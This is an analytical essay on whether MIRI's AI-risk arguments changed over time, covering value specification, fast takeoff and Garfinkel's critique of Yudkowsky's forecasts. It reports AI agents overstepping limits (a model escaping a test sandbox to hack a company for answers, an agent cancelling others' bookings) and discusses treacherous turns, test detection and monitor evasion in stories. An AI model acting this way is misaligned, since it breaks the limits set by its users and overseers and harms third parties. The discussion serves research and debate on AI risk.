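The first claim is the easiest to grade. MIRI's writers have denied in print since 2008 that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, so they are restating an old position when they deny it now. They were wrong about when machines would master language, but Bensinger and Yudkowsky have both said so, which makes this an open revision of a forecast.

The third claim counts as anticipated because the technical agenda and Soares's paper already relied on it as a premise before GPT-4. But the texts in this dispute don't reach the highest grade on the previous section's scale, because none of them names an observation about existing systems that would show the claim to be false. Barnett proposed two in 2024. One was an AI about as capable as a top human at long tasks on a computer that generally does what people intend and lets them shut it down or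 modify it. The other was a shop selling strawberries that nanotechnology had made identical down to the cell, in a world where AI hadn't killed everyone.

The second claim needs two grades because the old texts support different versions of it. The strong version is that it is hard to produce a function that stays accurate while a superintelligence searches for whatever scores highest. MIRI's writers clearly said this and still do, and GPT-4 hasn't shown it to be false. The weak version is that it is hard to get even ordinary human judgement about ordinary outcomes into a usable form. GPT-4 is good evidence against that. The burning building example and the Arbital page on limited tasks suggest that MIRI's writers also meant the weak version, while the comparison with cats counts against that reading. They probably implied it, but none of these texts states that a machine couldn't learn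 such judgement before superintelligence.

Barnett is therefore right that MIRI presented value specification as hard and important. Bensinger goes too far in saying that MIRI never considered an explicit function an important part of the problem, even if he meant only a function with ordinary human judgement. The Arbital pages give the difficulty of stating human values as a main reason to expect trouble, and Bensinger remembers the topic as a "nontrivial" part of the problem. But Barnett's evidence refutes only the weak version, which he has to assemble from examples and hints.

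On the second claim, MIRI most likely changed its emphasis, with a probability of perhaps 60%. The old texts discuss both the difficulty of specifying values and the difficulty of making AI care about them, and they often give more space to specification, while the replies of 2023 are nearly all about making AI care. Yudkowsky still says that a great deal of information has to get into an AI's preferences, so the premise hasn't been dropped. There is perhaps a 25% chance of a silent revision, in which MIRI's writers expected ordinary judgement to be hard to obtain and now say it was never important. The remaining 15% is for a plain restatement that many readers misunderstood.

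These figures are rough, and one passage could change them a lot. If someone found a passage from before 2022 in which a MIRI writer said that a machine with ordinary moral judgement would be a big step forward, silent revision would become the most likely verdict. A passage from the same period saying such a machine would hardly help would almost rule out silent revision.

The verdict also differs from person to person. A charge of silent revision fits Bensinger's statement best, although he wrote only one of the old texts above, and did so before joining MIRI. Soares still allows that up to a fifth of the problem lies in choosing the goal, which is compatible with what he wrote in 2016. Yudkowsky mostly denied something that Barnett hadn't said.

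### What AI agents did in 2026

By 2026, people were giving AI systems tasks to carry out on computers and websites, so the systems could be judged by their actions as well as their chat answers. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was supposed to take a hacking test inside an isolated system in July. The model escaped onto the internet and hacked into another company to steal the answers. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations.

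The gym booking looks like a mild version of the burning building, because the agent did what its user had asked in a way the user hadn't thought to rule out. Barnett had expected no dramatic failures at the cauldron task or similar ones in the near future. A lost place in a gym class isn't very dramatic, but breaking into a company during a test might count as a dramatic failure.

None of this counts against Barnett's original point about judging outcomes. Someone could describe the gym booking to the same model, without saying who made it, and ask whether it was acceptable. If its answer was no, the model would have the judgement Barnett credits it with and would have acted against it anyway. That would support MIRI's view that good moral answers don't solve the rest of the problem. It would also count against Barnett's later statement that models "usually" do what people mean, though "usually"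 allows for exceptions.

MIRI's old texts predicted the general pattern but not these cases. The 2007 post is mainly about a machine that pursues a stated goal and ignores whatever the statement left out. But Yudkowsky was writing about devices powerful enough to find plans that no human would consider, and a selfish human would think at once of cancelling someone else's booking. In a 2016 talk, he described an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it behaves well, because it can only get smiles by making people happy. When it becomes smarter, it proposes giving people heroin, and the programmers forbid this. Later it learns to predict what would alarm them and keeps its behaviour reassuring, and they are delighted by how many moral problems it gets right.

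That story contains the reply that good moral answers prove little, seven years before Barnett's post. It describes the agents of 2026 less well, because they misbehaved where their developers could catch them. On the grading scale, the old texts used the pattern as a load-bearing premise for superintelligence. For systems at the level of 2026, they were compatible with the pattern but didn't state it. Other explanations don't depend on MIRI's arguments. For example, developers reward agents for finishing tasks, so an agent may have learned to be too persistent.

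Two incidents also can't show how often agents behave like this, because people don't report the gym bookings that go well. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) proposes measuring the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did, but notes that there is no agreed way to do this yet. With such a measure, people could check whether the gap shrinks as models improve, as Barnett would expect, or starts to grow again once models can find stranger plans.

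## Worked case: did the argument ever depend on a sudden jump in AI ability?

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book has two sentences on fast takeoff in its introduction. Collier considered this a serious omission. She called fast takeoff "a key plank of previous iterations of the MIRI story" and argued that the new book still needs it. Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the institute had often discussed the idea, but that the case for danger doesn't depend on it.

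Nobody in this dispute denies that MIRI's writers expected AI to rapidly surpass human ability, so more quotations of that prediction won't settle the dispute. A reader has to find out which of their conclusions depended on that expectation.

### What counts as a jump

People use "fast takeoff", "FOOM" and similar terms for at least four claims:

- AI goes from below human ability to far above it in a short time, such as days or months.
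- One new system differs so much from earlier ones that what people learned from those no longer helps.
- AI improves because AI does the research.
- One system gets so far ahead that nothing else can stop it.

Each of these could be true without the others. AI could do all the research and still improve slowly if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Human engineers could also stumble on a method that makes a new system unlike anything before it, without any self-improvement by AI.

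In a comment under Harms's reply, Collier wrote that several of her drafts had tried to make distinctions of this kind, before she settled on the wording she later withdrew. The claim she kept is about a break with earlier systems. She still thinks the book requires "a pretty radical discontinuity between the first AGI and previous systems". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.)

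### Does humanity get only one try?

Collier starts from the book's claim that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Engineers rarely solve a hard problem if they can't learn from their mistakes, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to fail. But people are already making mistakes with AI systems and learning from them. Collier thinks this pessimism is justified only if today's systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything about one. If AI improves continuously, even quite fast, she expects more than one try.

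Harms replied that the number of tries doesn't depend on how familiar the problem is. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, but they get one attempt to deflect it, because a miss kills everyone. He wrote that experience with weaker AI is valuable practice on a related and probably easier problem, but it doesn't add a second attempt at the real one. He also objected to Collier's assumption that continuous progress is gradual. *AI 2027* had extended existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion.

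Harms's other evidence was the story in the middle of the book, about an AI called Sable. According to him, Sable can't improve itself much and doesn't become vastly superintelligent until humanity has lost control. He said Yudkowsky and Soares chose these limits to show that their argument doesn't depend on greater self-improvement or earlier superintelligence.

Collier read the same story as evidence for her side. Sable's developers set it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and in that time it works out for the first time how to get round its training and escape. Another commenter objected that earlier versions of Sable had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that its new abilities came from three engineering advances no stranger than the advances between real generations of models. Collier had also written that Sable invented a way of thinking that humans can't read. She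 accepted that its engineers had built in something of the kind, but pointed to a later page where its thoughts drift into what is effectively a new language.

Another commenter agreed with her that this is a sudden jump that breaks the developers' oversight, but thought Yudkowsky and Soares did not need the jump. An update might scramble the AI's reasoning enough to defeat the monitors without making the AI smarter.

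Much of the thread was about the difference between a jump and a threshold. AI could improve smoothly and still pass a point after which nobody can correct a mistake. One participant called an attempt to align an AI beyond that point a "sufficiently critical try", and said the book needs only the claim that there will be one. Another doubted that there would be, and compared AI to genetically enhanced people who get a little more capable with each generation and take over companies and governments by ordinary promotion. In that scenario, nobody builds "the superhuman" and finds out overnight whether it is friendly.

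The story contains a sudden jump in AI ability, but the one-try argument needs only a threshold. Collier's objection then becomes that gradual progress would give AI developers warning, so they could turn back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain why developers won't.

### What the dated texts used the jump for

Yudkowsky (2006) drafted "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter for Bostrom's book on global catastrophic risks, two years before the book came out. The surviving draft is dated 31 August, but a version was already circulating by 5 June, when Hibbard (2006) quoted a section of it in an email.

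In the draft, Yudkowsky describes a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends on whichever mind first passes some key threshold of intelligence. If so, someone has to get a friendly AI right on the first try, before anyone else builds a worse one. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability", though he declined to give a narrow range. But he added that if no sharp jumps happened, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs friendly, much as societies cope with a minority of criminals.

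This caveat is the best evidence for Collier. In 2006 Yudkowsky based the need to succeed on the first try on the first-mover effect, and he saw more room for error if AI grew slowly. He also described a disaster that needs no jump, in which one bad AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of the good ones and nobody can stop people from building more. "In this scenario we are doomed," he wrote, but he considered it unlikely. On this reference's grading scale, his 2006 argument includes only as an exception the claim that gradual AI would also be fatal.

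The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson followed in 2008. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, list the likelihood of a hard takeoff first among the debate's subjects. Hanson expected gradual change, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with each invention making the next one possible. Yudkowsky thought history contained sharper breaks. In his dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, a sceptic doubts that brains could make things without waiting for evolution to supply the machinery. A believer answers that the first molecule to copy itself would also have seemed like magic compared with everything before it.

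The debate shows that Yudkowsky cared a great deal about takeoff, but it is weak evidence that his whole case rested on it. He was answering Hanson, who disagreed with him about takeoff, so he would naturally have focused on it. When they debated again in 2011, the motion was about who would end up in control, and both sides could argue it without discussing whether anyone would die. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, states the motion as the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in earlier revolutions did.

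A short paper from the Singularity Institute itself is more useful. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of "a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". They wrote that many AI designs might look safe at first, and that some unsafe AIs might fake benevolence while weak, but that these designs could cause human extinction if people developed them to the point of an explosion. They said the explosion "may be sudden", and worried that AI would reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures. But they also wrote that it wasn't their job to predict whether the explosion would go well or badly.

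Yudkowsky's 2013 report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" defends a model of hard takeoff in one chapter and covers what AI would want in a separate section. The announcement, *New report*, distinguishes a FOOM in one project from a FOOM across the whole economy, and notes a "great open uncertainty" about the minimum needed to start one.

Bostrom put the speed of takeoff into a simple formula in *Superintelligence*:

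$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort devoted to improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel out and progress is steady. Bostrom considered a takeoff lasting decades improbable, but an exponential curve has no gaps, so even explosive growth under his formula needn't involve a break between one system and the next.

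| Text | What the writers expected | What they used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter, 2006 | Sharp jumps, more likely than not | Why the first AI has to be right first time |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | An explosion that may be sudden | Why safety measures may come too late |
| Yudkowsky's report, 2013 | Hard takeoff, with open questions | An account of growth, separate from what AI will want |
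| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Probably not a slow takeoff | Why one AI could gain a decisive lead |
| MIRI's web statement, February 2025 | Self-improvement that can feed on itself | One of several reasons for AI to surpass humans |

People outside the institute were already asking what would happen without an intelligence explosion. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, an early LessWrong post, accepts that Yudkowsky had given good arguments for FOOM and asks how to prepare in case he was wrong. Under another early post, *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, a commenter pointed out that AI risk "can occur without recursive self-improvement", since an AI could spread across the world's existing computers. The discussion uses the initials of MIRI's old name, so it probably dates from before 2013. It shows that the idea was available to MIRI's writers, but not that they relied on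 it.

### Which authors dropped the jump

Tom Adamczewski wrote *A shift in arguments for AI risk* while he was at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and published it on 25 May 2019. He found that Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* located the danger in the alignment problem (the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue what people want), assumed that AI ability would make a sharp, discontinuous jump, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely.

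According to Adamczewski, several steps between the premises and the conclusion need the jump:

- A single AI can gain a decisive advantage only if it is far stronger than every other AI in existence. That is hard to achieve if its rivals are close behind on the same smooth curve.
- People can't solve the alignment problem by trial and error if the first serious failure comes from a system that is already too powerful to stop.
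- An AI is likely to make a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it is strong enough to win, only if nobody has seen the trick before. With gradual progress, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people too early and get caught.

He then compared this with the arguments that had recently become prominent.

| | Alignment is the source of the danger | Sudden jump | Existential catastrophe |
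|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom in *Superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Christiano and Grace | Kept | Dropped | Left open |
| Writers worried about misuse, war or competition | Dropped | Not essential | Rarely on that scale |

Adamczewski thought Christiano and Grace had replaced the sudden seizure of power with a slow loss of influence. In their version, if businesses and governments deploy misaligned AI everywhere, human values gradually stop shaping the future. This only requires AI systems to become more capable than humans, without any one system outclassing the rest. He couldn't tell whether Christiano and Grace would call the result an existential catastrophe. The remaining writers feared that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would wear away what people value. Adamczewski noted that supporters had set out the newer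 arguments in much less detail than Bostrom's, and he wanted people to say which argument actually motivated them.

Christiano published his case for gradual takeoff in February 2018. He reasoned that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it, and that the mediocre one will already change the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, treats this disagreement as the successor to the one with Hanson. But Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be much faster than anything in economic history, so accepting his view doesn't mean accepting that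 there will be plenty of time.

Readers of Adamczewski's history doubted that gradual progress makes people safe. One thought developers might notice misalignment early but find it hard to fix, and keep using the systems because they worked well enough. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents while countries argued over what to do, and was confident only that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough. A third questioned whether the early and late arguments are so distinct. This reader argued that the old worry about whether an AI's values stay stable when it changes itself doesn't depend on speed, while the newer worry about arms races assumes that a sudden lead is worth having.

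In Collier's dispute, defenders can't have invented the gradual version to explain away chatbots, because the shift was visible three and a half years before ChatGPT. The shift also came mostly from different authors. Bostrom had relied on a jump and Christiano and Grace didn't, but a disagreement among three authors doesn't show whether MIRI revised its own argument.

### The load-bearing test, applied twice

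The test is to remove the premise of a sudden jump and see whether the remaining premises still support the conclusion. MIRI's critics and defenders have two conclusions in mind, that catastrophe is a serious risk and that it is nearly certain.

Write *p* for the probability of a radical discontinuity, and *b* for the probability of catastrophe without one. Suppose that catastrophe is 99% likely if the discontinuity happens. The overall probability is then:

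$$0.99p + b(1-p)$$

The next table shows how likely the discontinuity has to be for the total to reach 10% or 90%. Most people would call 10% a serious risk, and MIRI's leaders say the danger is above 90% unless governments act soon.

| Chance of catastrophe without a discontinuity | Discontinuity needed for a 10% risk | Discontinuity needed for a 90% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 30% | None | 87% |
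| 60% | None | 77% |
| 80% | None | 53% |
| 90% | None | None |

Anyone who gives gradual AI progress a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe can ignore sudden jumps and still be very worried. Someone who thinks gradual progress is fairly safe can still reach a 10% chance of catastrophe by allowing for a small chance of a jump. One reader of Adamczewski's history suspected that many people were in this second position, thinking a jump unlikely but worth preparing for. Their case for worrying depended on the possibility of a jump, even though they didn't expect one.

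Near-certainty of catastrophe requires much stronger assumptions. Harms wrote that catastrophe is "the likeliest outcome" even if progress is relatively slow. If that means 60%, a 90% risk requires being 77% sure of a discontinuity. Harms says only that Yudkowsky finds an explosion driven by self-improvement "at least somewhat likely". To reach 90% without relying on a discontinuity, MIRI's leaders must think gradual AI progress carries about the same risk.

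Harms sketched how they might defend this. He imagines Yudkowsky thinking that current safety research is useful but nowhere near sufficient, and that a decade of smooth progress wouldn't be enough for a civilisation as badly organised as ours. That position is coherent, but it still includes the premise that AI will improve faster than people learn to control it. One of Harms's supporters in the thread called that premise a "medium call". An only moderately likely premise can't support a nearly certain conclusion unless other premises make up the difference.

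Collier and Harms ended up close on this point. She wrote that the book's case might be plausible without a discontinuity, but she couldn't see why it would be certain. He agreed that the book doesn't show that everyone would certainly die, and said he would raise an eyebrow at a reader who came away from it as confident as Yudkowsky. Neither changed their view of the danger itself, which Collier also considers unacceptably high.

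MIRI has mostly changed its emphasis in arguing that AI poses a serious risk. Yudkowsky and colleagues were already worried in 2010 that AI would outrun safety measures, which can happen even in a slow takeoff if safety research is slower still. The claim that humanity gets only one try has changed more. In 2006, Yudkowsky derived it from a first-mover effect and thought humanity could get more than one try if AI grew slowly. In 2025, he and Soares revised the claim to cover slow growth as well.

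The revision doesn't look silent. Collier reports that Yudkowsky denies, in the present tense, that his arguments depend on fast takeoff, but she doesn't report him saying that they never did. Harms wrote that seeing why the argument doesn't depend on FOOM was one of the most useful things he got from the book. He works at MIRI, so he would hardly have needed the book to show him this if the older texts had made it obvious. But neither he nor Yudkowsky has said that the 2006 caveat no longer applies, so the revision isn't fully open either.

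The near-certainty is harder to trace back, because none of the older texts above gives anything like a 90% chance of extinction. Some of it probably comes from Yudkowsky's announcement in the early 2020s that the technical work wouldn't be finished in time. That announcement was an open revision and had little to do with takeoff.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Collier also wrote that Yudkowsky "once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time" between a village idiot and Einstein, but that AI has spent plenty of time there.

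The best-known source is Yudkowsky's post *My Childhood Role Model*, which first appeared on 23 May 2008, according to *[SEQ RERUN] My Childhood Role Model*. He complained that people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimp, the idiot and Einstein bunched together near the left and a lot of empty space to the right. He wrote that the two humans have the same brain parts and that a chimp couldn't tell them apart. In the 2006 draft, he had called the whole range between them "a small dot" on the scale from amoeba to human.

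These passages are about distance in the space of possible brains, and neither gives a time. To get a forecast from them, a reader has to add an assumption about how fast AI moves along the line. One LessWrong user added one, while acknowledging that they might be misreading the post. They reasoned that if GPT-2 was about as clever as a chimp and GPT-4 was past the village idiot, an Einstein should have followed within about a year.

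But Collier has better support elsewhere. In another part of the 2006 chapter, as later published, Yudkowsky imagines AI slowly passing the mouse and the chimp, then going from below the idiot to above Einstein in about a month. He says he doesn't find this exact scenario plausible, mainly because he doesn't expect self-improvement to proceed at a slow, steady pace. He was objecting to the slow part of the scenario, so he can't have expected AI to stay within the human range for long.

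Collier's paraphrase is therefore fair, except that it omits the condition that the AI is improving itself. The chatbots of 2023 to 2025 got better mainly because people trained larger models in better ways. They count against Yudkowsky's expectation that self-improvement would take over before AI had spent long at the human level, but they aren't evidence about what happens once it does. The single line also poorly describes systems that beat most people at mathematics but lose to a child at something else, because they have no one place on it.

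### Did Yudkowsky argue that AI's values would shift?

Collier and Harms also disagree about why AI was supposed to end up with bad values. According to Collier, Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that an AI improving itself into a superintelligence would undergo "a sudden and extreme value shift". If so, she wrote, it makes no difference that today's AI systems are grown by training rather than designed by hand, a point the new book emphasizes. Harms replied that, as he remembered it, this "was never the argument". He recalled that the problem was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or a procedure that would arrive at them.

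Memory is weak evidence on either side, but the 2006 text supports Harms. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought a friendly AI was impossible because any clever AI could rewrite its own goals. He agreed that it could but argued that it wouldn't want to. He wrote that he wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. But he worried that an AI might change its goals by mistake while editing itself, and suggested that it could check each change with a mathematical proof.

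Yudkowsky and colleagues repeated the point in 2010, with Gandhi refusing the pill. They concluded that most goals should stay stable if the AI can correctly foresee the effects of its changes to itself. These texts contradict the claim that the argument relied on a value shift. They support only the weaker claim that Yudkowsky saw accidental changes as a danger and wanted to prevent them.

There are two likely sources for Collier's reading. One is the example, from Yudkowsky's exchange with Hibbard, of an AI trained on smiling faces. Early on, the AI can't cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles, so nobody corrects it for doing so, and by the time it can, correction comes too late. The AI wants the same thing all along, but from the outside its values seem to change suddenly. The other source is Soares's 2022 post about a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend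 to new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. Collier says Soares still believed in the value shift that year. If she had that post in mind, she was reading a later idea into an earlier text.

She was also slightly wrong about what Yudkowsky assumed in 2006. He hoped that people would design AI carefully, but he also described one path to catastrophe in which researchers build an AI through an "accretion of working algorithms", without a deep understanding of how the whole system works, and believe it will be friendly anyway. The book makes a similar complaint about AI that people grow.

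### A premise that Yudkowsky says he uses less

In replying to Collier on this point, Harms quoted a remark Yudkowsky had made in conversation a few days earlier. Yudkowsky said the book "does not go very hard on the old Fragility of Value thesis", because current technology isn't good enough to produce "that kind of close miss".

The old thesis was that an AI with nearly all human values could still ruin the future by lacking one. Yudkowsky's example of a close miss is an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music and freedom. He now expects a cruder failure, in which training gets a few values roughly right in the situations it covers, but a powerful AI pushes those values to their extreme in other situations and produces a result nothing like what its developers hoped for.

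This is a good candidate for an open revision, because Yudkowsky named the old thesis, said the book leans on it less, and gave a reason. But he didn't say the thesis was false, and he could consistently worry about close misses again if developers became much better at instilling values. "Change of emphasis" therefore seems the better description of his views in general.

The book's argument has changed more than that. Someone who relied on fragility had to show that a small error is fatal, while the book has to show that the error will be large. Evidence that today's methods come close to human values would hardly have weakened the old argument, but it would directly weaken the new one. The replacement premise dates from at least 2006, when the galaxy of tiny smiles illustrated it. Researchers can test it on a small scale by training a system to score outcomes as people do, searching for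 the highest-scoring outcomes, and asking people whether they like them.

The announcement reached few people. Yudkowsky made the remark in conversation, and Harms published it in a list of what he called nitpicks. A reader of the book who knew the old blog posts would notice only that fragility had become less prominent.

### What measurements of AI progress can settle

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. This figure has grown roughly exponentially for several years.

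This trend supports Harms's point that progress can be continuous without being gradual. A sustained speed-up caused by AI doing AI research would support Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate, and a levelling-off would support Hanson's. But METR's figure measures which tasks models can do, and a lab whose models handle day-long tasks may still have to wait for computing power or human decisions. A smooth trend so far also doesn't rule out a break later.

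No new measurement can show what Yudkowsky claimed in 2006, or whether his conclusion depended on it. If AI research suddenly accelerates, his forecast of a jump will look much better. But MIRI's defenders couldn't count that as a success for the 2025 book's argument, because they say it works just as well without a jump.

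## What a verdict says about the authors and about the argument

When a critic shows that an author improvised a claim, people usually conclude that the author's present argument is false, that the author deserves less trust, or that the old evidence for the argument no longer counts. Any of these conclusions can be right, but none follows from the verdict alone.

In another version of the example, Hale, the invented writer on AI, wrote in 2012 that dangerous AI systems would misbehave openly in safety tests. By 2026 powerful systems are passing their tests, and Hale says for the first time that they pass because they can detect when they are being tested.

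### Three conclusions

Hale's new claim may be true even though Hale thought of it late. Researchers can test it, and the result won't depend on what Hale wrote in 2012. Even Barnett, whose dispute with MIRI was about old texts, said that present arguments matter more than those of ten years ago. The verdict matters only to readers who believed Hale because Hale seemed to have foreseen the test results. They have lost that reason and should go back to what they would have thought without it.

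Whether the old evidence still counts depends on which premise it supported. Suppose Hale cited two experiments in 2012. In one, a program learned to exploit a bug in a maze instead of solving it. In the other, programs that had learned to cheat did so as readily in front of their testers as elsewhere. The first experiment still helps Hale, because the new argument also needs the premise that training can produce the wrong goals. The second supported the old prediction and now counts slightly against the new prediction.

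Readers trust an author for both judgement and candour. Hale's failed forecast gives them a reason to put less weight on Hale's next one, but no reason yet to think Hale dishonest. If Hale announced the change, they have also learned that Hale reports mistakes. If Hale made it silently, they should ask to see the passage before accepting a claim like "I said so in 2012", but they can check Hale's other arguments as easily as before.

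### Readers who can't check the argument

Someone who can test every step of an argument has little use for its author's record, but few readers can do that with AI risk. In later reflections on *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel gave the example of having ten hours to form a view on some application of nanotechnology. He would want to know what people who had already studied the question believed, rather than try to learn chemistry and engineering himself, and their past mistakes would help him decide whom to listen to.

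Even readers who find the AI risk argument convincing may have to rely on someone else for the probability, which can matter a great deal. In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Rohin Shah gave the example that preventing a pandemic from wiping out humanity makes a lasting difference only if AI doesn't wipe out humanity anyway. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 50% should therefore halve the value of that work, while someone who puts it at 99.99% should divide the value by 10,000. Shah had heard only secondhand that 99.99% was Yudkowsky's estimate, and another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%, which would still mean dividing by 20.

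Richard Ngo thought people mostly need experts to help them decide which ideas to take seriously. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but called him one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. In a new field, Ngo wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry." Someone who never made bold claims would have no embarrassing ones on record.

Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky could be unusually innovative even if his probabilities didn't deserve unusual weight. He later added that the first person to take an idea seriously may have done so early because they were too confident. This seems right, so a failed forecast is a poor reason not to read Yudkowsky. It is still a fair reason to hesitate before adopting his probability of extinction, especially for a reader who can't say why it should be 95% instead of 30%.

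### Garfinkel's six examples

Garfinkel wrote most of *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* after Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", which treated human extinction as virtually certain. He thought the essay was frightening people more because of who had written it than because of its arguments. His own estimate of the risk this century was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He wanted readers to give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

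| What Garfinkel criticised | Period | How he classed it | A point in Yudkowsky's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default | Up to 1999 | Fairly clear-cut | He was about 20 |
| Expecting his small team to have a substantial chance of building AGI before 2010 | 2001, possibly later | Fairly clear-cut | The forecast came with a warning |
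| Confidence that AI would advance suddenly, in one place, with little computing power | 2008 | Disputable | Some researchers still expect a sudden advance |
| Treating the early AI risk arguments as nearly decisive | Early 2010s | Disputable | His defenders still find them strong |
| Relying on coherence arguments | Mid-2010s | Disputable | Garfinkel later considered dropping this example |
| Not acknowledging the mixed record | Up to 2022 | "Somewhat meta" | He had disowned his earliest writings |

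Only the first two are forecasts that had clearly failed by 2022. The fourth and fifth are disagreements about how good an argument was, so readers who like the argument won't count them as errors.

Two of the examples also look milder in context. The Singularity Institute forecast its AI for between 2005 and 2020, most likely 2008 or 2010. In the next sentence, which Garfinkel didn't quote, it called this "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. In the 2008 debate, according to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week once AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel's footnote shows that Hanson had raised the number. Yudkowsky answered that it didn't sound right except for the very last stage, and that getting AI to the critical point would take some number of years. His forecast is still extreme, as Garfinkel says,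 but less so than Garfinkel's main text suggests.

Garfinkel headed his list "some cherry-picked examples", said that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky, and put his own chance of wanting to correct something at around 50%. He thought cherry-picking was normally bad but fair when people already respect someone highly and that person often points to his own successes.

He explained his method only afterwards. Some years earlier, he had read old papers, posts and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. When he wrote the post, he used the first examples that came to mind. He then realised he couldn't show that they were representative, so he dropped that claim and called them cherry-picked. But in his reflections he still says that Yudkowsky made such a prediction "at each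 stage of his career", and a commenter pointed out that the two clearest examples come from the same, very early stage.

The loudest objections were about those two. One commenter compared the nanotechnology forecast to a dumb high-school essay. Yudkowsky had made a similar point before Garfinkel wrote. On his website, he asked readers to treat whatever he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In a dialogue, he mocked himself as "a certain teenaged futurist" who had expected nanotechnological war before 2015. He thought it unreasonable to hold a 19-year-old in 1999 to standards that his community hadn't yet adopted, and gave the young man credit for being wrong plainly enough to notice.

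Garfinkel replied that most teenagers don't conclude that a technology will kill everyone within a decade and then start an organisation to deal with it. He also thought the old forecast was strikingly similar to the new one.

An author who disowns a forecast no longer believes it, but the forecast still failed. If the author also explains the mistake and now works differently, the failure is weaker evidence about the next forecast. Yudkowsky does some of this in his dialogue. But his cut-off doesn't cover everything. Garfinkel also cites a post from about 2005 in which Yudkowsky seems to have thought that a theory of his might let a very small team build AGI. That post and the 2008 debate are better evidence about his later judgement than anything from 1999, because he was older and the subject was AI.

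Garfinkel later accepted that readers could fairly call his central thesis under-supported. He hadn't worked out how to weigh Yudkowsky's errors against his expertise, and said he should either have defended the conclusion or presented the post as just some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. The examples in the post do support the weaker claim that new readers shouldn't assume Yudkowsky has an exceptionally good forecasting record.

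### What a fair sample would require

A list of errors is weak evidence of how reliable someone is if they have made many predictions. Suppose a good forecaster is wrong 10% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time, and each has made 100 independent predictions that people can now check. The chance of at least six errors is about 94% for the good forecaster and almost 100% for the poor one, so finding six barely helps a critic tell which forecaster made them. But if the critic picks ten predictions at random and six are wrong, that result is about 800 times as likely from the poor forecaster.

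For a record as long as Yudkowsky's, a fair sample would need at least the following:

- A list of all the predictions the critic can find, including comments and talks, made before anyone grades them. The critic then draws some at random from each period, so that neither 1999 nor 2022 dominates.
- The same rule for successes and failures. If a vague remark can count as a miss, an equally vague one can count as a hit.
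- Separate columns for forecasts that have failed, forecasts that are still open, and arguments that the critic thinks are weak.
- One entry for several forecasts that depend on the same assumption, since they will tend to fail together.
- A comparison with other people who made equally bold claims at the time. Garfinkel's conclusion was comparative, but he examined only one person. Hanson, for example, had praised Cyc, an AI project that Garfinkel considers a clear dead end.
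- A note on what each probability means. Ngo pointed out that some people report what their own reasoning suggests, while others first adjust for what everyone else thinks. The second group will look more cautious even if its reasoning is no better.

Graders also need to agree on what counts as correct. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers credit him with 86% accuracy. Luu graded the same predictions and got 7%. When grades differ this much, the choice of grader matters more than the choice of sample, so each side should appoint a grader.

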